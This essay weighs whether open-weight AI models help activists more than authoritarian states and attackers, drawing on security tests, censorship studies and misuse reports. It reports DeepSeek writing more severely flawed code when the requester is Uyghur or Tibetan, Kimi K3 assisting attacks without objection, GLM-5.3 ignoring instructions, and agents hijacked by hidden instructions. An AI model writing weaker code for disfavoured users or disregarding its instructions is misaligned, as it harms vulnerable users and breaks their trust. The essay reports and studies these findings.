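When the prompt didn't say who the code was for, 19% of DeepSeek's answers contained vulnerable code, close to the 16% that Lawfare gives for a Western open-weight model in the same test. When the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, the share with severe flaws rose to 27.2%, an increase of about 43%. DeepSeek refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans. CrowdStrike could read the model's reasoning and found that it often planned the task in detail before refusing.

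In a follow-up, the researchers asked DeepSeek for a complete website for a Uyghur community. The site looked finished, with a sign-up page and password storage, but it never checked who was logged in, so anyone could open the administrator's page and see sensitive data about the members. The researchers repeated the request several times and got severe flaws every time, whereas a website for a football fan club had milder ones. An activist who can't code would probably not notice the flaws until somebody had copied her membership list.

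CrowdStrike doubts that DeepSeek trained the model to sabotage anyone. It suggests, as a possible explanation, that training in the Party line may have taught the model to associate words like "Uyghurs" with something bad, and that this affected the code it writes. Researchers call this kind of side effect emergent misalignment.

The evidence is fairly good for DeepSeek-R1, with some reservations. The AI judge was 91% accurate on 85 answers that a person had also scored. Its mistakes could explain the result only if it scored code for Tibet more harshly than other code. CrowdStrike also highlighted some of the largest effects among 121 descriptions, and the largest effects in a list that long are usually partly due to chance. The company sells security products, so it has an interest in alarming results. DeepSeek-R1 came out in January 2025, and CrowdStrike's report doesn't cover the Kimi,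 GLM or Qwen models that an activist would more likely use now. The weights of many of those models are public, so another lab could run the same test on them.

Until someone does, an activist can leave her group's name out of the prompt and add it afterwards, because a sign-up page for Uyghurs works the same way as one for football fans. A programmer should still check the code.

Digital Watch reports that CAISI's 2025 tests also found DeepSeek's models far more vulnerable than American ones to hidden instructions that hijack an agent. GLM-5.2 did much better in July 2026, when CAISI tried 31 publicly known attacks on it and none worked. When an automated system searched for new attacks, GLM-5.2 held out longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the closed American ones. The weakness appears to come from engineering rather than politics, and Z.ai has reduced it.

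### Correcting a Chinese model

Defenders of open weights can reply that outsiders can find and fix such problems, as Perplexity tried to do when it fine-tuned DeepSeek-R1 to remove censorship. So far, stopping a model from refusing has been much easier than removing its slant.

Ko compared a Qwen model with a copy edited to stop it refusing. When asked about the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown, the original refused in 23 of 27 answers and the edited copy never did. But the edited copy still agreed that Taiwan is part of the People's Republic, in English and in both Chinese scripts. It also used some of Beijing's official names for the events of 1989 without attribution. An activist who downloads an "uncensored" version and finds that it discusses Tiananmen could easily conclude that the problem is fixed.

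Companies have made much the same mistake. The Japanese company Abeja used government grants to build a model on Qwen2.5. When Colville and colleagues asked it in Japanese about human rights in Xinjiang, one answer included the words "I am inclined to support the official position of the Chinese government." Models that companies in California and Germany built on DeepSeek behaved similarly. The researchers blame the cost of thorough retraining, which discourages developers from doing more than they must.

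The San Francisco company CTGT had more success with distillation. It trained a new model on the outputs of DeepSeek V4 Flash, then gave both models 152 pairs of prompts, each with one prompt about China and a similar one that wasn't. DeepSeek answered that there was no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs, while the new model answered that evidence shows the state held them in "internment-type facilities". Albergotti reports that the censorship didn't carry over to the new model, but that CTGT tried only one pair of models and didn't find out why.

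Earlier results, however, suggested that distilled models keep the original's bias. CrowdStrike also tested a smaller model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and often found stronger biases than in the original. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) describes R1's censorship as carrying over to models distilled from it. CTGT designed its model for financial reasoning, so the model may have learned mostly from text where the Party line rarely came up. If so, distillation would remove the slant only when the developer chose the training text carefully.

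A simpler option for an activist is to give the model standing instructions. Ko gave the edited Qwen model four sentences that described Taiwan as a sovereign state and told it not to present Beijing's claims as fact. Its answers then sided with Taiwan almost every time, in all three forms of writing. Ko points out that the instructions stated the facts being tested, and that opposite instructions would presumably have worked too. Standing instructions suit a dissident who knows her subject and wants a leaflet written her way, but they won't help when she asks about something unfamiliar and can't recognise a slanted answer.

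### American and European alternatives

An activist can also avoid Chinese models altogether. For a laptop, she could choose Inkling 2 Mini, one of Google's Gemma models or OpenAI's smaller gpt-oss model. For a server, she could use Large 4 from the French company Mistral, or Beam, which the American startup Reflection AI released in early October. Zhou gives Beam's size as 501 billion weights, so it would need about 250 gigabytes of memory at 4 bits per weight.

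The best Chinese models are still more capable than these large alternatives, which matters most for long agent tasks. A group could use a Chinese model to build the donations page, for example, and an American one to summarise reports on Xinjiang. Asking both models the same question would also reveal some slants, though not those they share. The results for Nvidia's Bolt suggest that American models need this check too.

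Chinese models are also getting harder to distinguish from others. Albergotti mentions that the American company Cursor based its Composer 2 coding model on Moonshot's Kimi 2.5. The US government hasn't settled how to treat such models, although a Senate defence bill would bar the Pentagon from using many models derived from Chinese ones.

### Whether China will keep releasing weights

China's government has encouraged open release for years. Colville and colleagues trace this to the 2021 five-year plan, which urged developers to share their code so that Chinese technology would advance faster. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, Xi Jinping called on countries to "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing".

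Xi also told them to "ensure security and controllability". Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, warns against treating the speech as an unconditional endorsement of open weights. Webster argues that China's leaders want both openness and control and haven't decided how to balance them. They could stop a Chinese company from publishing weights, but they allowed the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3.

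Webster sees several reasons for this. Open releases put Chinese technology into products around the world and draw investors' attention to Chinese startups. They also undercut expensive American models. Chinese companies are short of chips, so it helps them when foreign users supply their own hardware to run the models.

Webster thinks Beijing doesn't worry much about its own dissidents, because the strongest models need expensive hardware and anyone who tried to reach large numbers of people online would leave a trail. Webster considers cyberattacks on Chinese interests a more likely reason for a crackdown. The R Street Institute's *Model Panic* said in July that Beijing already appeared to be considering limits on foreigners' access to its most advanced models.

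The companies could also decide on their own to stop releasing open weights. Moonshot's releases have won it attention abroad, but it wants foreign users who pay. If it decided that it was losing subscribers because the weights were free, it could keep the next Kimi model closed without any order from Beijing.

If the releases stopped tomorrow, the dissident would keep the models she had already downloaded, and they would translate and draft as well as they do today. But she would have to supply newer facts herself, such as the text of a law passed after the models were trained.

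An activist who relies on a host would be less secure. Maple could keep running Kimi K3.1 Pro, but hosts run the models that customers pay for, and most customers would eventually move to something newer. A small human-rights group couldn't afford to run such a large model itself.

She would also miss out on improvements like GLM-5.2's better resistance to hidden instructions. Attackers would keep looking for ways to trick the old models, and few outsiders could afford to retrain the largest ones. Companies such as Cursor and Abeja would have to find other models to build on, so the loss would also hurt some products that don't look Chinese. Laptop users would lose the least, since they already have a good American model they could use instead.

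## Whether open weights help activists more than governments and attackers

Anyone can download an open-weight model, including police searching for a dissident and criminals who break into hospital networks for money. Gladstein notes in *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* that authoritarian states, especially China, already use AI for surveillance and censorship. That gives activists a reason to use AI too, but it doesn't show who gains most when a developer publishes a new model.

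### Counting only what a release adds

A group gains from a release to the extent that the new model lets it do more than it could with its next-best tool. A secret police force that already has a better model gains nothing from downloading the new one, however much harm it does with AI.

The scores below are invented to illustrate the comparison. Each score, out of 100, is how much of its intended work a group can do before or after a lab publishes a large model that is good at both agent tasks and hacking.

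| Group | Next-best tool | Score with that tool | Score with the new model | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activists | An older open-weight model on a protected host | 40 | 60 | 20 |
| Rich state | A similar model from its own developers | 85 | 87 | 2 |
| Poor state | Imported surveillance software and an older open-weight model | 45 | 60 | 15 |
| Criminal gang | An older open-weight model and stolen accounts on closed services | 50 | 70 | 20 |

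The rich state has the highest score but gains the least. Activists gain more than either government and as much as the gang. Equal gains don't make the release neutral, because a point may do more harm in one group's hands than it does good in another's. If each of the gang's points does twice as much harm as an activist's point does good, the harm from the gang's gain outweighs the good from the activists' gain by 40 to 20, even before counting the poor state.

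Now suppose the lab publishes a small model that translates Persian well and can barely hack. A dissident who has only a laptop might go from 20 to 40. The gang would stay at 50, because its old tools work better for its purposes than the model does. So the answer can differ from one release to the next, and there may be no single answer for open weights as a whole.

A model's origin also matters. Moonshot and DeepSeek have to obey Beijing, so Chinese police could probably get their models even if the weights stayed secret. Iran and Belarus have no leading lab, so their police would gain more from publication. This fits Dario Amodei's view that open release is irrelevant to his main fear, an authoritarian state with the most powerful AI.

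### What Chinese police and prisons use

*The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), published by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank, is the fullest account of China's use of AI. It draws on procurement documents, job advertisements and state media to document the use of AI in policing, courts, prisons and online censorship. HRF, Gladstein's employer, paid for the work.

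Much of the surveillance they describe doesn't need a language model. Chinese police spent the 2010s linking facial-recognition cameras with phone trackers and biometric databases. In late 2022, just before ChatGPT came out, the police used these systems to find people who had protested against covid lockdowns and warned them at home. Some of the protesters had covered their faces and never spoken to an officer.

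Language models have joined these systems since then. The table's last column is a judgement based on ASPI's findings.

| Use in China | What it runs on | Does it depend on open weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Finding people in public places | Cameras, face recognition, phone trackers | Mostly not |
| Analysing police data | DeepSeek, added by many local bureaus in 2025 | Partly |
| Preparing prosecutions | Systems by the Chinese company iFlyTek, with DeepSeek added in some places | Partly |
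| Profiling prisoners | DeepSeek, in Fujian province | Partly |
| Censoring posts | Platforms sold by Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance | Probably little |
| Monitoring speech in Uyghur and Tibetan | Models the state pays for | Probably little, since DeepSeek is too weak in these languages |

Some of these uses are alarming. Fujian's prison authority says it uses DeepSeek to predict prisoners' behaviour from their communications, family backgrounds and risk reports. In Shanghai, prosecutors who want probation when software recommends prison have to explain why and fill in an approval form. Chinese courts acquitted only 418 people in 2024, so software that makes leniency harder could do a lot of damage.

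It is less clear how well any of this works. Ryan and colleagues warn that officials and vendors both have reasons to exaggerate, and they describe generative AI in the city surveillance systems as at a relatively early stage. In *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, Cheung and Lau (2025) similarly found that most police applications were pilots, and that officers used DeepSeek mainly for drafting documents and other basic tasks. Their source for the last point is a 2024 book that predates widespread police adoption of DeepSeek, so that point deserves less weight than the rest. They also found dozens of army procurement notices for DeepSeek-based tools over six months, on a site that posts about 25,000 notices a day.

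The table entry is "partly" because the answer is uncertain. Beijing could have ordered DeepSeek to supply the police privately. But a county police bureau could install free weights on its own servers within weeks, without waiting for a national contract, and many did so in early 2025. Publication probably made adoption faster and cheaper, even if the Chinese state could have obtained the same capabilities without it.

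How much poor states gain from open weights is the hardest to estimate. A government with money can buy a finished surveillance system from China, which ASPI says is the world's largest exporter of AI surveillance technology. A poorer government could use a free model to summarise thousands of intercepted messages without a foreign supplier. Belarus would have reason to want this, but ASPI's evidence is nearly all about China.

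### The autocrat's calibration dilemma

The political scientists Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) argue in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, published in the *Journal of Democracy*'s April issue, that AI helps autocrats less than people assume. They point out that a system for predicting who is dangerous needs a threshold. If the police set it low, they punish many harmless people and may provoke a backlash, but if they set it high, they miss real opponents. Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that better engineering can't remove this trade-off because real threats are rare, people change their behaviour when someone watches them, and local officials manipulate the figures.

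An invented example shows why rarity matters so much. Suppose a city of 10 million people contains 1,000 who will organise protests.

| Threshold | Organisers flagged | Organisers missed | Other people flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low: flags 90% of organisers and 1% of everyone else | 900 | 100 | About 100,000 |
| High: flags 30% of organisers and 0.01% of everyone else | 300 | 700 | About 1,000 |

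Fewer than one in a hundred people on the list is an organiser at the low threshold, but raising it to the high threshold leaves most of the organisers free.

Anastasopoulos and Lian say Chinese authorities swing between the two, tightening before sensitive dates and loosening abruptly when people get angry. They call this "threshold whiplash". Their main example is the end of the zero-covid policy. Local officials enforced lockdowns rigidly for nearly three years, protests spread across the country in November 2022, and Beijing announced a sweeping relaxation on 7 December. The example shows a government retreating after it pushed too hard, but it isn't a clean test of their theory about prediction, because the lockdowns were a public-health policy and the economy was also under strain.

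The dilemma is weaker where a government doesn't mind punishing innocent people. A backlash can restrain a ruler only if people are able to protest. ASPI describes early software in Xinjiang that wrongly classified some people as high risk, and police had orders to follow it without question.

Language models could also make the low threshold more practical. Officers can't read the messages of 100,000 people, but a model can, and it could cut the list to a few thousand before officers visit anyone. It would make mistakes too, so the dilemma would remain on a smaller scale. This is one way a capable open-weight model could help a poor state considerably, since these models are best at reading large amounts of text.

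Activists mostly avoid the problem because they rarely need to predict anyone's behaviour. If a model mistranslates a speech, the activist can correct it. Police can also correct a model's mistakes when they use it for paperwork, which may be why so many of the reported uses are routine.

### What closed models let companies see

A company that can read activists' prompts can also read prompts from censors. The best-documented case is the Chinese law-enforcement user whom OpenAI caught. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) gives far more detail about the campaign than outsiders would normally get.

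In mid-October 2025 the user asked ChatGPT to help plan an operation to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who soon became Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later the user asked it to polish a report on the operation, which had evidently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. OpenAI then found matching hashtags and cartoons on several websites, most of which had almost no views.

Other reports the user pasted in described more than 100 tactics against critics of the Chinese government. Operators had spread a fake obituary of the dissident Jie Lijian, with photographs of a gravestone. Some had posed as US immigration officials to frighten a dissident. One province claimed to have 300 people doing this work. Their results were often poor. One unit recorded over 50,000 posts on Western platforms, but fewer than 150 got more than 300 shares or comments.

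The refusal achieved little, but the exposure was useful because dissidents who read the report can learn, for example, that operators may provoke them into an argument and then file thousands of complaints about their replies. If the user had polished the reports with a local model, no outsider would have learned this through ChatGPT.

The same user claimed that teams in the province had experimented with locally run copies of the open-weight models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5. OpenAI couldn't confirm this, but it had previously caught users in China who wanted to use open-weight models to monitor social media and write phishing emails.

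OpenAI's later reports have the same pattern of officials and propagandists using a closed model that their own country could have replaced:

- In June 2026 it described two groups of accounts, probably Chinese, in *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*. One wrote comments blaming data centres for higher electricity bills.
- In August it banned Russian accounts that promoted a fake research institute in Israel, according to *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026).
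- In October it banned Russian accounts behind a front organisation in Latin America and Iranian ones behind almost 100 articles with false bylines. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that the Russians mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors.

Anthropic has caught state hackers in a similar way. In November 2025 it reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had attacked about thirty organisations, using Claude for most of the work, and had broken into a few of them. Anthropic closed the accounts and warned the victims.

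These cases overrepresent careless users, because a disciplined intelligence service would run its own model, and no company could report on it. CyberScoop also notes that most of the state-linked users OpenAI caught were making limited use of AI to support existing operations. The reports are good evidence that companies running closed models sometimes expose repression, but it is hard to judge from them how much repression depends on AI.

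Gladstein faces an awkward trade, since open weights give the dissident the same privacy as the official who is trying to ruin her reputation. She probably gains more, because her government may arrest her for using ChatGPT, while the official's won't arrest him. But activists as a group lose each time an operation moves from ChatGPT to Qwen, where OpenAI can't detect it. They would also lose if OpenAI offered everyone private inference, unless its automatic checks for misuse worked without a person reading the chats.

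### Hackers and the people they attack

The industry's July letter argues that broad access helps defenders. The signatories reason that attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need comparable models to find and fix flaws first. They add that closed models can also be stolen or misused. Amodei replied that wide access was at least as likely to favor attackers.

Open models are improving at hacking fairly quickly. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro and found that they matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months.

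Averages like this hide large differences on the hardest tasks. In July, AISI and its American counterpart tested how far Kimi K3 could get towards exploiting each of 41 real flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code. Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, a record for open-weight models, while the leading American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). Kimi K3 also helped with every kind of attack without objecting, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

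GLM-5.3, released in August, also did well in tests reported in October. The security firm Irregular gave it 13 simulated multi-stage attacks, and it completed three of them at least once. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that this was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model, and that GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions in separate tests.

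There is some evidence of harm outside the laboratory. Bloomberg's *China’s Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (2026) reports researchers' claim that Chinese state-affiliated hackers had more than doubled their attacks since they began giving routine tasks to AI and using it to write malicious software. This isn't a strong argument against publishing weights, because the hackers are Chinese and could have used DeepSeek's models without a public download, and other things may have changed over the same period.

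The lag between closed and open models gives defenders time to fix flaws. Suppose a closed model learns to find a new kind of flaw in January and an open one can do it in June. A bank that uses the closed model and repairs its systems by March is safe from attackers who have only the open one. A hospital that takes a year to install updates is exposed for seven months. If the lag shrinks to one month, the bank is exposed too. AISI also warned that the narrower gap leaves defenders less time to prepare, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

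This example assumes that defenders can use the closed model, but they often can't because its filters block requests that look like hacking. A defender studying an attack asks many of the same questions as an attacker. Wei (2026), in *How a Chinese model stopped a cyberattack when US guard rails failed*, argues that an attack on Hugging Face in July proves closed models aren't inherently safer. Wei's article is an opinion piece, and one incident can't show which side gains more overall. But the incident fits the letter's argument that defenders shouldn't have to depend on a few companies' filters.

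Open weights arguably help defenders who have staff and act quickly, and hurt those who don't. Most activist groups are in the second category. They run small websites on old software, have no security team, and attract attackers who work for governments.

### Biology

Amodei's strongest example is biology. He worries that a sufficiently capable model could help someone turn a virus into a pandemic weapon quickly and with common materials, while developing and distributing a defence would take years. Vaccinating a population takes far longer than patching software, which a company can do on a million computers overnight.

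AISI's tests suggest that the knowledge part of this worry is serious. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* says the best models now outperform experts with doctorates at answering open-ended biology and chemistry questions, writing laboratory procedures and troubleshooting lab work. AISI estimates that open models generally trail closed ones by four to eight months. If the gap in biology is similar, open models will reach that level within a year of closed ones.

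A beginner who gets expert-level answers from a model still needs practice, equipment and materials to do laboratory work. The central uncertainty is how much a model helps someone without training, and test scores can't resolve it.

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI examined what attackers would gain from it that other downloadable models didn't already offer. Its researchers fine-tuned the larger model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking. It still scored below o3, a closed model that OpenAI was already selling and didn't rate as highly dangerous. Compared with other open models, it added at most a little in biology. OpenAI therefore published the weights. But OpenAI was judging its own product, and both open and closed models have improved a great deal since.

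### A decision that nobody can reverse

Nobody can recall published weights, and Amodei adds that it is very difficult to monitor how people use them. A lab that publishes a dangerous model therefore can't correct the mistake, while a lab that holds back a harmless one for six months leaves dissidents with an older model for that time. When a lab doesn't know whether its model is dangerous, waiting usually risks less harm.

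The argument has limits, though. The first lab to publish a model with a dangerous ability does most of the damage, and later ones add little. The harm from a release also fades if people fix the flaws the model can find, which happens faster in software than in medicine. Delays also do harm if they become permanent, which is partly why AI Frontiers argues for "openness by default at the frontier".

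Moonshot has adopted a rule that tries to account for this. When it announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, it said it aimed not to publish weights "that would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026).

The rule is weaker than it sounds. If "absolute frontier" includes closed models, Moonshot could publish a model that hacks as well as Anthropic's best without breaking the rule. That could give a criminal gang an ability it lacked, because Anthropic restricts access to its strongest models and monitors their use. The gang's gain depends on how much better the new model is than the best one it could already use without being caught, which is usually an open one. A stricter rule would compare each release with earlier open-weight models, as OpenAI partly did.

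### Safeguards inside the weights

Because users can train away a model's refusals, a more promising safeguard is to keep dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it.

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), researchers from AISI and the nonprofit lab EleutherAI filtered dangerous biology text out of the training data and trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. They then tried to undo the protection by training the models on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed. The models resisted this far better than models with ordinary safeguards, and were no worse at unrelated tasks. But they could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, so an attacker with the right documents would get around the filter. The models were also far smaller than Kimi.

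Moonshot says it did something similar for hacking in Kimi K3.1 Pro by removing cyber-related data from the training text and from the practice exercises used later in training, while keeping general coding skills. If this worked, it is good news for activists, because K3.1 Pro is also the strongest open-weight model on general tests and on tasks for agents. The claim needs independent testing, since a model that writes and debugs code very well may be able to infer a good deal about hacking without that data.

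Filtering also makes models less useful to defenders. Moonshot argues that open models help organisations check their own software, including old systems that nobody else looks at, and a model with less security knowledge will be worse at this. A government may decide for Moonshot whether to filter. In October China proposed export controls on AI technology that generates malware, along with limits on tools that find security flaws.

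Hedlin wants safer open-weight models to be a national priority for the United States. This would suit Gladstein better than most proposals from people worried about risk, because it would give dissidents more models to choose from.

### What campaigners for a pause have said

Gladstein writes that groups working to ban or pause AI development in particular ignore the difference between open and closed weights. Their best-known statements support him, because they don't mention open weights. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter asking labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The institute's much shorter statement of October 2025 called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence.

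But some campaigners have made open weights their main subject. In September 2023 Holly Elmore, who went on to lead PauseAI US, organised a protest outside Meta's office in San Francisco against the release of the Llama models. The protesters called the release "irreversible proliferation". They understood the distinction but drew the opposite conclusion from Gladstein's.

He could argue more convincingly that these campaigns pay little attention to what dissidents would lose, which neither of the institute's statements discusses. A pause on training the largest models would not take away anything a dissident has already downloaded. Open models might catch up with closed ones if the pause let developers train up to the same limit. The conflict would be over enforcement, because once the weights of a very powerful model are public, anyone with enough chips can keep improving it. People who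 want a pause to hold therefore have a strong reason to oppose publishing those weights.

### Which models the two sides disagree about

Both sides accept open release for weak models and argue about strong ones, though neither has said exactly where the line between them falls.

| Kind of model | Example | What activists would use it for | Is its release in dispute? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fits on a laptop | Inkling 2 Mini | Translation, drafting, simple websites | Hardly |
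| Needs a server, and trails the best closed models by some months | Kimi K3.1 Pro, GLM-5.3 | Long agent tasks, more complex software | Yes |
| Matches or beats the best closed models at hacking or biology | No open-weight model yet | Little that the others can't do | Yes, most of all |

Amodei's proposals would not stop a dissident from using an open-weight model to translate testimony or write a leaflet, as long as regulators keep the threshold well above models that can run on a laptop. Activists also don't need a model that can break into a browser or advise on viruses. *How AI Agents Are Empowering Human-Rights Defenders* lists booking travel, running surveys, preparing financial reports and contacting people among the tasks agents can do for them.

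Gladstein's hopes and Amodei's fears overlap in the middle row, because the skills that make a model a good agent also help an attacker. Still, general ability and hacking ability don't rise exactly together. GLM-5.3 scores well below Kimi K3.1 Pro on general ability, but it set the record in Irregular's hacking tests shortly before Moonshot published Kimi's weights. If independent testers find that Kimi K3.1 Pro is worse at hacking than GLM-5.3, developers could give activists most of what they want from an agent while giving attackers much less.
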